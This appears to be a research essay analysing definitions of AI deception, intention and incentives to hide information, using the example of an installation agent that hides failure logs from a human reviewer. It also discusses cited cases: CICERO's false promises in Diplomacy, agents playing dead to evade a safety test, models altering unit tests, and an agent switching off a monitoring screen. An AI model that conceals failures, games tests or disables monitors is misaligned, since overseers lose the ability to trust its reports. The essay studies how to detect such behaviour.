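Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause a value of Z only if the graph has a directed path from its decision through Z to its utility, which is also the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. Without such a path, holding Z fixed doesn't change the agent's payoff, so minimality removes Z. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, they construct a model in which the agent intends a value of Z. In that model, each variable on the path takes its highest value when the one before it does, and the agent's utility depends only on the last variable.

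The two definitions nevertheless make different comparisons. Take the broken installation and the lenient human:

- For the control incentive, the agent's choice stays the same and the log changes. Hiding would give 0 instead of 1 if the log still read "broken".
- For intention, the log stays the same and the agent's policy changes. Showing the log when it nevertheless stays blank would give 1, as much as hiding, so the blank log is the reason for hiding.

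A control incentive must also hold under every optimal policy, so it is a property of the task. Intention is a property of the policy an agent actually follows, which need not be optimal, and it depends on what the agent believes about the task. Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of belief with Louis, who sets out to murder his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he believed they were two different people. Similarly, an agent that hides logs to save disk space, and believes that nobody reads them, doesn't intend the approvals that follow.

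The shared criterion can therefore rule out both a control incentive on the log and any intention regarding it: the agent has neither if no path runs from its choice through the log to its reward. If there is such a path, both are possible, and we need to know the agent's utilities and beliefs to tell whether it has either. Researchers can't simply look these up in a trained network, so in practice they have to infer intentions from behaviour.

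### Belief as behaviour

Deception also involves beliefs, and the installation graph has no variable for them. The usual solution in this literature is to define belief by what someone would do. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) put it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent believes a proposition φ if

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

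The lenient human approves when the log is blank. She would also approve if she saw that the installation works, and she would reject it if she saw that it is broken. She therefore believes that it works. If it is broken, her belief is false.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this "acceptance" and note some consequences. Nobody can believe both φ and its opposite, or hold a false belief about something they directly observe. If someone would act the same way whether φ is true or false, her behaviour doesn't reveal what she believes about φ. A reviewer who approves everything, even after reading "broken", therefore has no belief about the installation in this sense, so no agent can deceive her about it.

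This kind of belief depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Suppose the agent hides every log and the human knows it. She correctly puts the probability that an installation works at 0.8. If approving a broken one reduces her utility by 2, she approves, so under this definition she believes that it works. If it reduces her utility by 5, she rejects, so she believes that it is broken. Her opinion of the software, in the ordinary sense, is the same in both cases.

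The definition also applies to AI systems, and there is some evidence that it is useful for them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that describing highly capable language models as holding beliefs helps predict their outputs, and that outputs generally become easier to predict this way as capability rises. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) likewise treats beliefs and intentions as tendencies in behaviour, and finds that models show them more or less consistently depending on their size, fine-tuning and prompt.

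### Deception

Sahbane and colleagues combine intention and belief in a definition of deception. An agent S deceives an agent T about φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

They illustrate it with a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees that choice but not S's strength, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

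In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. S then expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest policy of retreating when weak would give it 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would give S 3, so S intends T not to attack. When S is weak, T acts as though it had seen that S is strong, and would have attacked if it had seen otherwise. S defends whatever its strength, so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong. All three conditions hold, and S has deceived T. (Sahbane and colleagues write here that S doesn't believe it is weak, but the condition they need is that it doesn't believe it is strong.)

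The installation example works in the same way. Take the lenient human and the agent that hides only the logs of broken installations. When the installation is broken:

1. Guaranteeing approval would make showing the log as good as hiding it, so the agent intends her to approve.
2. She acts as though she had seen "works", which is false.
3. The agent acts on having seen that the installation is broken. It would have shown the log if it had seen that the installation works.

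Hiding the log is therefore deception, even though the agent has said nothing false. Starace and colleagues stress that the definition covers omissions and misleading truths as well as lies. A deceptive game character in their research relied on misdirection instead of fabrication 95.8% of the time, so checking its statements for errors would have caught very little of its deception.

Under this definition, the second condition also means that an agent can deceive someone whose beliefs are calibrated. When the agent hides every log and the human knows it, she correctly expects one approval in five to be a mistake. She still has a false behavioural belief each time the installation is broken, and the agent deceives her each time. This holds even if the agent can't see the installation's state. It gains by hiding every log only because some installations are broken, so it intends her approval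 in those settings without knowing when it is in one. Many people would hesitate to say that she was deceived about a risk she had estimated correctly and chosen to take.

### The decision, not the belief

In the ordinary sense, someone who deceives intends to cause a false belief. Sahbane and colleagues' definition instead requires S to intend T's *decision*. T must also have a false belief, but S need not intend or even cause it.

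This makes the definition too broad in some cases. Suppose the installation works, the agent shows the log, and the strict human approves. She assumes the software licence has been paid for and would reject the installation if she knew it hadn't. The agent has seen that the licence is unpaid, but it has no way of telling her and would show the log whether or not the licence was paid. It intends her approval, since she would have rejected a blank log. She has a false belief about the licence, and the agent doesn't share it. All three conditions hold, so under the definition the agent deceives her about the licence by showing her a correct log about something else.

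One way to exclude this case is to add a variable for what she believes and require the agent to intend its value. In the original example, her belief that the installation works would lie on the path between the log and her decision. Suppose the agent showed her the log of a broken installation, but she was certain to believe that the installation works anyway. She would approve, and the agent would do as well as if it had hidden the log. The agent therefore intends the false belief as a means. Nothing the agent does affects her belief about the licence, so the agent can't intend that belief.

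The stricter definition distinguishes the hidden log from the unpaid licence, but the modeller must decide what affects the human's belief and how that belief affects her decision. The behavioural definition of belief was attractive because it required only what the human sees and does.

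## Can an incentive to hide stand in for deceptive intent?

Developers can usually say what a system is rewarded for and what a human will see of its work, but they rarely have a reliable account of what it believes or intends. If deception and an incentive to keep a human uninformed always occurred together, developers could test for the incentive without having to determine the system's beliefs or intentions.

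### Six cases

In four of the six cases below, installations work with probability 0.8, the human loses 2 if she approves a broken one, and she is lenient, approving unless the log reads "broken". The other two cases, the filtered list and the calibrated human, use their own numbers. The last three columns apply the definition of deception used by Sahbane and colleagues, which requires that the agent intend the human's decision and that the human hold a false belief the agent doesn't share.

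| Case | Incentive to keep her uninformed | Agent intends her decision | She has a false belief | Agent deceives her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that gains from approval hides a failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that gains from an error-free log hides a failure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An assistant filters a package list, and the human knows that it does | Yes | Yes | No | No |
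| An agent that gains from approval hides the log of a working installation | Yes | No | No | No |
| A human who correctly puts the chance of success at 2/3 approves a hidden failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewards hiding, but the trained agent shows every log | Yes | No | No | No |

The incentive and the definition agree in only two of the six cases. This doesn't tell us how often they agree in practice, because most of the six are borderline. The incentive is present in all six, so these cases can reveal false alarms but not deceptive intent that occurs without the incentive.

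The familiar case is an agent that gains from approval. When it hides a failure, it gets an approval it would otherwise have lost, and the human acts on a falsehood that the agent doesn't believe.

### An agent that wants a clean log

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the log contains no error and 0 if it reads "broken". A developer might choose this reward to encourage careful work. The graph then has an arrow to the agent's utility from the log but not from the human's decision. Showing every log earns the agent 0.8 on average, and hiding the broken ones earns it 1. The lenient human approves the broken installations and loses 2 each time, as before.

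The agent's reason has changed. If the log of a broken installation were certain to be blank anyway, the agent could choose to show it and still get 1, so it intends the blank log. If her approval were certain instead, the agent would still get only 0.8 for showing the log. Her approval is a side effect whatever the numbers, because the graph has no path from her decision to the agent's utility. Under the definition, the agent doesn't deceive her, although she ends up with the same false belief as the human whose agent wanted approval.

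The incentive test does flag this agent, which hides the logs of broken installations under every optimal policy. The agent's choice directly affects only the log, so "always show" is a fair comparison.

That result depends on how the modeller draws the graph. Suppose the scorer reads a log file and the human sees a copy of the file on her screen. If the file and the screen are separate variables, the agent's choice directly affects the file, and the effect on the screen is a by-product. No available policy both gives her an informative screen and leaves the scored file free of errors, so the working definition no longer applies. The agent is like the system that reports a diamond's location in coordinates nobody can read. To detect this case, the modeller has to treat the file and the screen as one variable or ask separately what the human loses as a by-product of the agent's other goals.

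Another option is to widen the definition of deception to include oblique intent, which covers almost certain side effects. Since the lenient human approves every blank log, the clean-log agent would obliquely intend her approval if it foresaw that approval. But an agent trained only to keep logs clean may have no representation of a human reader. Applying the wider definition would therefore require finding out whether it has one, which the incentive test does not require.

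### The other four cases

The assistant that removes incompatible versions from a package list has the incentive to hide, because all its optimal policies remove entries. If the human knows that the assistant filters the list, she correctly infers that a missing version is either unavailable or incompatible.

If she thinks the list is complete, even the definition of deception gives an awkward result. Suppose version 1 is available but incompatible, and she always installs the lowest-numbered version she sees. The assistant removes version 1, so she installs version 3, just as she would if she had seen that version 1 was unavailable. She would have installed version 1 if she had seen that it was available. She therefore falsely believes, in the behavioural sense, that version 1 is unavailable. The assistant doesn't share this belief, since it would remove version 1 in any case, and it intends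 her choice. So it has deceived her about availability while helping her get what she wants. If it told her about the filter, the deception would end but the incentive would remain.

When the agent hides the log of a working installation, the human correctly believes that the installation works, and she would have approved it even if she had seen the log. The agent still has an incentive to hide the log, because the incentive is a property of the task as a whole rather than of each particular case.

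In a variant of this case, the agent mistakenly thinks the installation has failed and hides the log to get it approved. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses a similar mistake in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definitions, the prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about where the comrade was. Likewise, the agent tried to deceive the human about the installation but did not, because the belief it gave her was true.

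The calibrated human knows the policy the agent has committed to, and approves blank logs although a third of them conceal failures. When she approves one of those failures, she has a false belief by the behavioural standard, but she was right about the probability that a blank log conceals a failure. Emmons and colleagues therefore avoid the word "deception" in such cases. We can apply the incentive test without choosing between the two notions of belief, because the agent benefits from hiding under either one.

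In the last case, training would reward hiding, but the agent never discovers this. Suppose an untrained agent hides one in every 10,000 broken logs. If one installation in five is broken, 10,000 training installations will contain an expected 0.2 hidden failures, and the chance that there are none is about 82%. If there are none, the trained agent shows every log and gets 0.8 when it could have got 1. With 100,000 training installations, the chance of at least one hidden failure is about 86%, and training can then reinforce hiding. The incentive is therefore weak evidence about the agent the developer has now, and better evidence about the one she might get by training for longer.

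### Reasons to use the incentive anyway

The main advantage of substituting an incentive to hide for deceptive intent is that a developer can check for the incentive before training. She can write down what the system will observe, affect and be rewarded for, whereas intention is a property of a policy, which doesn't exist until the system is trained. The graph alone can rule out a control incentive on the human's observation. If it doesn't, she can add numbers to work out whether the agent gains by informing the human or by hiding things from them. In an example as small as the installation one, she can easily list and check every policy.

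Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, describe a system whose incentive was plain from the rules of the game it played. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances to conquer territory, and tried to train it to be "largely honest and helpful". In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there, and told Germany that it was ready to attack. Winning at *Diplomacy* depends on what the other players do, which depends partly on what CICERO tells them, so the game rewarded false promises regardless of what Meta intended. This incentive is clear without a diagram, but a similar one would be easier to overlook in a coding tool whose reward counts error messages.

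Using an incentive to hide in place of intent also avoids having to say what a machine believes. Ward and colleagues point out that Pacchiardi and colleagues defined lying by language models without mentioning intent, on the grounds that intention isn't clearly defined for such models. Some researchers use a model's written reasoning as a proxy for its beliefs and intentions, but Chen and colleagues, in their survey, consider it uncertain whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention. We can examine a reward and a log without settling that question. Park and colleagues mention AI agents that learned to play dead during a safety test meant to eliminate the faster-replicating variants. We can see that the test favoured playing dead without deciding whether those agents intended anything.

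How much the false alarms matter depends on the standard we want AI systems to meet. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Anyone who agrees has some reason to accept a test that flags an undisclosed filter, although a stricter standard doesn't imply that every filter is deceptive.

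### What the test gets wrong

The filtered list is the clearest example of an incentive to hide without deceptive intent, since a helpful assistant can have the same incentive as one that earns a commission on a particular version.

The graphical part of the test alone flags nearly every system trained on human feedback, whether or not the best policy informs the evaluator, so it can't help a developer choose between them. The full working definition distinguishes them better, but it requires numerical inputs, including an assumption about how the human responds.

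A test based on incentives can also miss intent. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose users prefer either comedy or drama. A user watches if the recommender matches her preference or shows her something addictive, and the recommender gets a reward of 1 whenever she watches. Its two optimal deterministic policies are to match her preference and to always show addictive content. Because matching is optimal, a test that flags only what *every* optimal policy does will not flag addictive content, even though training could produce either policy. The same problem arises with the agent facing the strict human, which neither gains nor loses by hiding a failure.

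A model can also pick up misleading behaviour from its training data. Park and colleagues cite the finding that language models often repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. A model trained to imitate text gets no reward from what a later reader believes or does, so its training task gives it no incentive to mislead that reader. It may still leave out its own failures if it has learned from reports in which people leave out theirs.

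Finally, the agent may act on a different graph from the one the modeller draws. Suppose an agent learns to hide failures in a task where approval matters, and its developers then move it to a task where nothing depends on approval. The new task contains no incentive to hide failures, but if the agent still acts on its old model, it may keep hiding them to win approval.

### Two ways to narrow the test

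One possible repair is to let the incentive stand in for deceptive intent only if the hidden observation is requisite for the human's decision, meaning that the graph allows it to carry information about her payoff beyond what her other observations provide. Another is to do so only if hiding the observation leaves her worse off.

| Case | Is the observation requisite? | Her average payoff if the agent hides | Her average payoff if it informs her | Worse off on this occasion? |
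|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains from approval | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Agent gains from a clean log | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Filtered list | Yes | 1 | 0.53 | No |
| Working installation | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| Calibrated human | Yes | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Agent never learned to hide | Yes | 0.4, if it had learned | 0.8 | No |

Requiring the observation to be requisite doesn't change any of the six cases. It does rule out some other, trivial cases, such as hiding a version number that the human already has in front of her.

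The graphical test can also miss an agent that exploits how people actually read. Suppose the human and the agent both have access to the full log, and the agent decides only whether to display a red banner when the log reports a failure. The human reads the log only if she sees the banner, and otherwise approves without reading it. Under the test, the banner is nonrequisite because an ideal reader would already know everything in it from the log. But by suppressing it, the agent raises its approval rate from 0.8 to 1 and cuts her average payoff from 0.8 to 0.4.

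Requiring harm works better on these cases because it excludes the helpful filter and still includes the clean-log agent. Harm must be defined, though, as either a lower average payoff or a loss on a particular occasion. The agent that hides every log harms the human on average, but not when the installation happens to work. A developer choosing a reward would care about the average, while someone investigating an incident would care about what happened in that incident. Neither definition handles the agent that never learned to hide. Before training, the developer can calculate only that an optimal agent would get a payoff of 0.4, and she can't tell from the task that this agent will get less.

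The harm requirement also depends on the human's utilities, which the developer may not know. And it excludes harmless deception. Mahon gives the example of a husband who thinks his wife's new dress is ugly but tells her that it looks good, a white lie that is harmless but still intentionally deceptive. The assistant that shows a false computing node to learn what the human prefers is a similar case. The harm requirement makes this a test for harmful concealment. That may be what a developer most wants to find, but she shouldn't report the result as a finding about deception.

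### Definitions that leave out intention

An incentive to hide would be closer to deception if deception didn't require intention. Under Park and colleagues' definition, an AI system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs or goals.

The clean-log agent fits this definition. Its blank logs regularly lead the lenient human to believe that broken installations work, because the agent is optimising for logs without errors. The disclosed filter doesn't fit because it produces no false belief, and neither does the agent that never learned to hide. In these cases, the definition is equivalent to the incentive test plus a requirement that false beliefs actually result. Checking that requirement involves observing the trained system and its users, which gives up the advantage of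 testing before training.

Chen and colleagues also leave intention out of their definition, but they require that the sender stand to gain from the receiver's response and that the receiver's belief differ from the sender's, even if the receiver's belief is true. The agent that hides a log because it mistakenly thinks the installation has failed therefore meets the condition on belief, even though the human is right that the software works. On a natural reading, the agent with the calibrated human meets it too, because the agent knows that the installation is broken and the human thinks it probably works.

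Even if we drop intention, the clean-log agent is hard to classify as long as the sender must benefit from what the receiver does, because the agent gains nothing from the human's approval. Chen and colleagues offer two ways around this. They count potential and indirect gains, such as continued use of the system, so one could argue that the agent benefits because satisfied users keep it in service. They also allow the receiver to be an evaluation system, and count a model that alters unit tests to pass a coding evaluation as deceptive. On that reading, the agent deceives the scorer, and the human only happens to read the same log. But a scorer that only has to check for error messages has made no mistake, unless we take an error-free log to be its evidence that the software works.

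A definition this broad could also cover an innocent error that happens to please the user. To exclude such errors, Chen and colleagues look for three signs of strategy: the misleading signal becomes more likely as its value to the system rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably affects the receiver's beliefs and actions. These signs depend on the particular policy, so the incentive alone doesn't establish them.

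### What the philosophers require

Mahon takes the traditional definition of deceiving to be intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In his example of an unintended case, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say Steffi has deceived Paul. Many others insist that deception must be intentional and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. They would say that the clean-log agent misleads the human but does not deceive her.

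Philosophers also disagree about whether hiding something can be deception when no false belief results. Suppose someone removes a section of the newspaper so that a reader won't learn of a distant earthquake. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call this *negative deception*, because it prevents her from acquiring a true belief. Mahon sets out the opposing argument that the reader is only ignorant, just as someone can be ignorant of the capital of Estonia without thinking that it is Riga.

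An incentive to keep a human uninformed is an incentive to prevent her from learning something. Whether she also forms a false belief depends on how she interprets a blank log. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition of deception comes closest to this incentive because it doesn't require intention and includes preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. But it also includes *allowing* someone to remain ignorant, so an assistant that knows about the earthquake and doesn't mention it would count as deceiving her.

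Most philosophers would require intention even for the weaker charge of withholding information. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, extracts a list of criteria from the philosophical literature and checks formal definitions against it. By these criteria, deception must be intentional, succeed, and work through evidence that the deceiver provides. Withholding information is a separate notion that must also be intentional, as when an estate agent deliberately doesn't mention that the last tenant left because of noisy neighbours.

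The evidence requirement excludes some cases of hiding a log that the incentive test includes. Suppose the human approves a broken installation because a colleague told her the software is reliable, but would have changed her mind if she had seen the log. Her false belief comes from the colleague, not from evidence the agent gave her, so by Heidenreich's criteria the agent hasn't deceived her. The agent still gained from hiding the log, and she would have been better off seeing it.

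The disagreement with Park and colleagues is partly about the purpose of a definition. Mahon analyses the concept of deception and leaves aside whether deceiving is wrong. Park and colleagues describe their interest as more behavioural than philosophical, and argue that for reducing risk, what matters is whether a system behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a person. A developer deciding whether to change a reward can reasonably take their side, but whether anyone meant to mislead matters a great deal when deciding who deserves blame for a false report.

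### Manipulation and covertness

Carroll and colleagues (2023) analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, harm and covertness. By their definition, a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Ward and colleagues object that it isn't precisely clear what acting "as if" pursuing an incentive means, and offer their own definition of intention to make such language precise. The clean-log agent doesn't fit easily under Carroll and colleagues' definition either, because its incentive is to change a log rather than a person.

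Neither the incentive nor Blackwell's order measures covertness, meaning whether the human is kept from noticing that information is missing. A blank log and a forged log that always reads "works" are equally uninformative about the installation, but the human can see that something is missing from the blank one. A list with entries removed looks complete unless the assistant discloses the filter.

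More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applied the idea to the system's objective. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. This definition separates the two package assistants, because the one with the commission has an objective the human doesn't know about, while the helpful one's objective is to do what she asked, even if she doesn't notice the filter. To apply the definition, we need to know what she understands about the assistant's objective, but neither the installation graph nor the package example has a variable for this.

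*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. The paper therefore uses the shift in a user's beliefs as a measure of manipulation. Such a shift is evidence that the agent influenced the user, but an honest adviser can also change someone's mind.

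### What the incentive is evidence for

An incentive to keep a human uninformed shows that the task lets the agent score higher by giving her less information, so further optimisation may push it in that direction. This gives whoever chose the reward a reason to reconsider it. That reason is as strong for the clean-log agent as for the one that gains from approval, because the human makes the same mistakes with both.

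The two agents would behave differently if the human got a monitoring screen that reported failures independently of the log and that the agent could switch off. The agent that gains from approval would have a reason to switch it off, because hiding the log would no longer get failures approved. The clean-log agent would gain nothing by doing so. A developer who knew only that both agents had an incentive to hide the log would not foresee this difference. She could foresee it by also asking whether each agent has an incentive to control the human's decision, since the path criterion for that incentive is the same as the one for intending to control the decision.

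Checking for both incentives doesn't show what policy the agent learned in training. An agent may never have learned to switch off the monitor even though it has an incentive to, or it may switch off the monitor without an incentive in its present task because it learned to in another. We can say that an agent hid a particular failure in order to get approval only if we show that it would have acted differently if hiding the failure had not affected approval.

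## How can such an incentive be found in an actual system?

Before training, a developer can check whether her chosen reward creates an incentive to hide information from a human by drawing a causal influence diagram of the system and working out what would score well. She can then test the trained agent by changing what hiding the information achieves and seeing whether the agent still hides it.

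### Drawing the diagram

For an agent whose installations a human reviews, the steps are:

1. Draw the training process. Include everything the agent can observe or change, everything that affects its reward, and the arrows between them.
2. Mark what the human or grader observes. If a scorer reads one copy of the log and the human reads another, give each copy its own variable.
3. Fix the human's policy, or estimate it from her decisions.
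4. Look for a directed path from the agent's choice through her observation to the reward. Without one, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on what she sees.
5. If there is a path, add numbers to find out whether the agent gains by informing her or by hiding things, and how much.

The diagram describes the training process because systems usually adapt during training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat keeps behaving the same way, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning have a fixed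 policy after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

Estimating the human's policy can take a lot of data. Suppose the agent must switch logging on or off before it knows whether the installation will work, and the human follows any log she can read. The agent's average reward is 0.8 with logging on, and with logging off it equals the share of blank logs that she approves. If she approves 42 out of 50, switching logging off seems to gain the agent 0.04. But the 95% confidence interval for her approval rate runs from about 0.74 to 0.94, so the agent might instead lose reward. If she approves 420 out of 500, the interval narrows to between 0.81 and 0.87, and switching logging off probably increases the reward. An agent that sees the outcome first is easier to assess, because it gains by hiding failures if she approves any blank logs.

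### What PyCID computes

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python package that automates the path check and some of the arithmetic. The user lists the arrows and says which variables are decisions and which are utilities. From this information alone, the package finds the variables that admit value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives.

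Once the user adds probabilities and payoffs, the package can compute optimal policies, the effects of interventions and the value of information. *Recent Releases of pycid* on ecosyste.ms also lists a function for computing the value of control. For games, the package finds Nash equilibria and Pfeffer and Gal's reasoning patterns.

In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed the size of instrumental control incentives, and incentives in games with several agents, as future work. According to the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page for version 0.8.2, the incentive checks still cover diagrams with one decision. The functions that Fox and colleagues describe don't include Blackwell's comparison of observations, so a developer who wants to know whether the agent gains by hiding information has to compare the observations herself.

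### An omitted arrow

The software can only check the arrows it receives. Everitt and colleagues describe a content recommender that might alter users' opinions to get more clicks. They propose rewarding it instead for the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but the diagram has no arrow from those opinions to the reward, so the software finds no instrumental control incentive on them.

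Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the *original* user would click. If it learns from people who have already read the system's earlier posts, their changed opinions affect its predictions, and the diagram needs an arrow from opinions to predicted clicks. That arrow puts the opinions on a path from the posts to the reward, so the diagram no longer rules out an incentive to influence them.

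For example, suppose the system shows each user either two apolitical posts or two political ones. Users click on an apolitical post 50% of the time and on a political one 40% of the time, but seeing one political post raises the chance of a click on the second to 90%. A model of the original user predicts 1.0 clicks for the apolitical pair and 0.8 for the political pair. A model trained on users' actual clicks predicts 1.0 and 1.3. With the second model, the system gets more clicks by showing the political pair, because the first post changes how the user responds to the second.

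Kenton and colleagues analyse the same redesign and find that the recommender's policy can depend on how people update their opinions. They find the arrows by experiment. In their simplest example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter changes this probability to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left, which shows that its choice depends on where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues prove that enough experiments of this kind recover the whole diagram, including which variables are decisions and which are rewards. The proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason.

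*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes this algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. It also objects that the modeller has to decide which variables count as mechanisms, such as the rule that places the cheese. Essentially the same model leads to opposite conclusions about whether there is an agent, depending on whether it includes these variables. For a system with a frozen policy, each experiment would require retraining it.

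### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues use similar interventions to infer what an agent intends without knowing its utility function. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle* Γ, a function that gives the policy the agent would follow after each possible intervention on its environment. If the agent follows π in the original model M, it *behaviourally intends* certain outcomes of π if guaranteeing them would change its policy:

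$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}})$$

In the model on the right, the variables **Y** keep the values they have under π in the settings **W**. Like the subjective definition, which refers to the agent's own beliefs and utilities, this definition requires that no smaller set of variables or settings be enough.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The oracle must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility after every intervention. The agent must not depart from the reference policy unless doing so gives it strictly more utility.

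To see why, suppose an agent hides failures but switches to showing them when approval is guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't change the reward from hiding, because the agent was already getting those approvals by hiding. Since the agent is optimal and now shows the failures, showing them must give at least as much reward, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if showing gives more reward than hiding once approval is guaranteed, an optimal agent must switch. If the two give the same reward, it might keep hiding, and the second condition excludes this.

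The installation example is one of these ties, since the agent gets 1 either way once approval is guaranteed. A developer can break the tie by subtracting 0.05 from the agent's reward for each log it hides. Hiding only the failures then gets the agent 0.99, which is still more than the 0.8 it gets from showing everything when approval isn't guaranteed. Once approval is guaranteed, showing everything gets it 1, so an optimal agent switches to showing everything.

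Ward and colleagues apply the definition to agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and continued to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Strictly, the definition requires testing every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

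Ward and colleagues also tried some prompts on GPT-4, which they argue is roughly a policy oracle because it adapts to what its prompt says. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, and it stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but not if the user had said "apple". When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. These are a few exchanges with an old model, and the results depend on judging whether two replies differ in meaning.

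GPT-4 translated one prompt's French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the test is wrong. Alternatively, naming it may have made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm, in which case the original translation may have been intentional. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

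### A test for hiding

A developer can use the same approach to find out why an agent hides failures. The table shows the predicted behaviour of four agents when an installation is broken, the human is lenient, and hiding carries the small penalty.

| What the developer guarantees | Seeks approval | Seeks a clean log | Seeks both | Hides from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hides | Hides | Hides | Hides |
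| The human approves whatever the log reads | Shows | Hides | Hides | Hides |
| The log is blank whatever the agent does | Shows | Shows | Shows | Hides |
| The scorer's copy is blank, but the human's copy depends on the agent | Hides | Shows | Hides | Hides |

When the log is blank whatever the agent does, "shows" means that the agent doesn't try to suppress it.

If a blank log is guaranteed, an agent rewarded for approval and one rewarded for the log both stop hiding, because both intend the blank log, so this test can't distinguish them. Guaranteeing approval does distinguish them, because only the agent rewarded for approval then shows the log. An agent rewarded for both also keeps hiding when approval is guaranteed. To tell it apart from an agent rewarded only for the log, the developer needs to separate the scorer's copy of the log from the human's.

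The agent has to know that approval is guaranteed. If the developer secretly brings in a reviewer who approves everything, an agent that acts before the review can't respond to the change, so all four agents will keep hiding. The developer can train a new agent with the guarantee in place, which tests the reward, or tell the already trained agent about it, which tests what that agent has learned.

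Telling the agent that approval is guaranteed risks repeating the problem with the translation prompt. "The reviewer will approve this whatever the log says" might lead a model to reason about honesty or a possible trap. The developer can check for this with a control sentence on the same subject that changes nothing, such as "The reviewer will approve this if the log has no errors." If the model also stops hiding when given that sentence, the guarantee of approval wasn't the cause. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the developer should compare how often it hides over many runs.

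### What the agent learned

The developer can't determine from the diagram which goal the agent will learn. The lenient human rejects only logs that report an error, so a reward for approval and a reward for a clean log give the same score in every training episode. Either reward could produce an agent that pursues the other goal. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level until the researchers moved it. To separate the two goals, training would need some episodes in which the human hears about a failure from another source or approves a log that reports an error.

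Recent studies of language models also cast doubt on the assumptions behind the behavioural test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on navigating small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and its routes differed substantially from those it took without the key. The equivalence theorem assumes that agents change policy only when they gain by it, but for a model like this one, a change in behaviour may only be a response to a distracting object.

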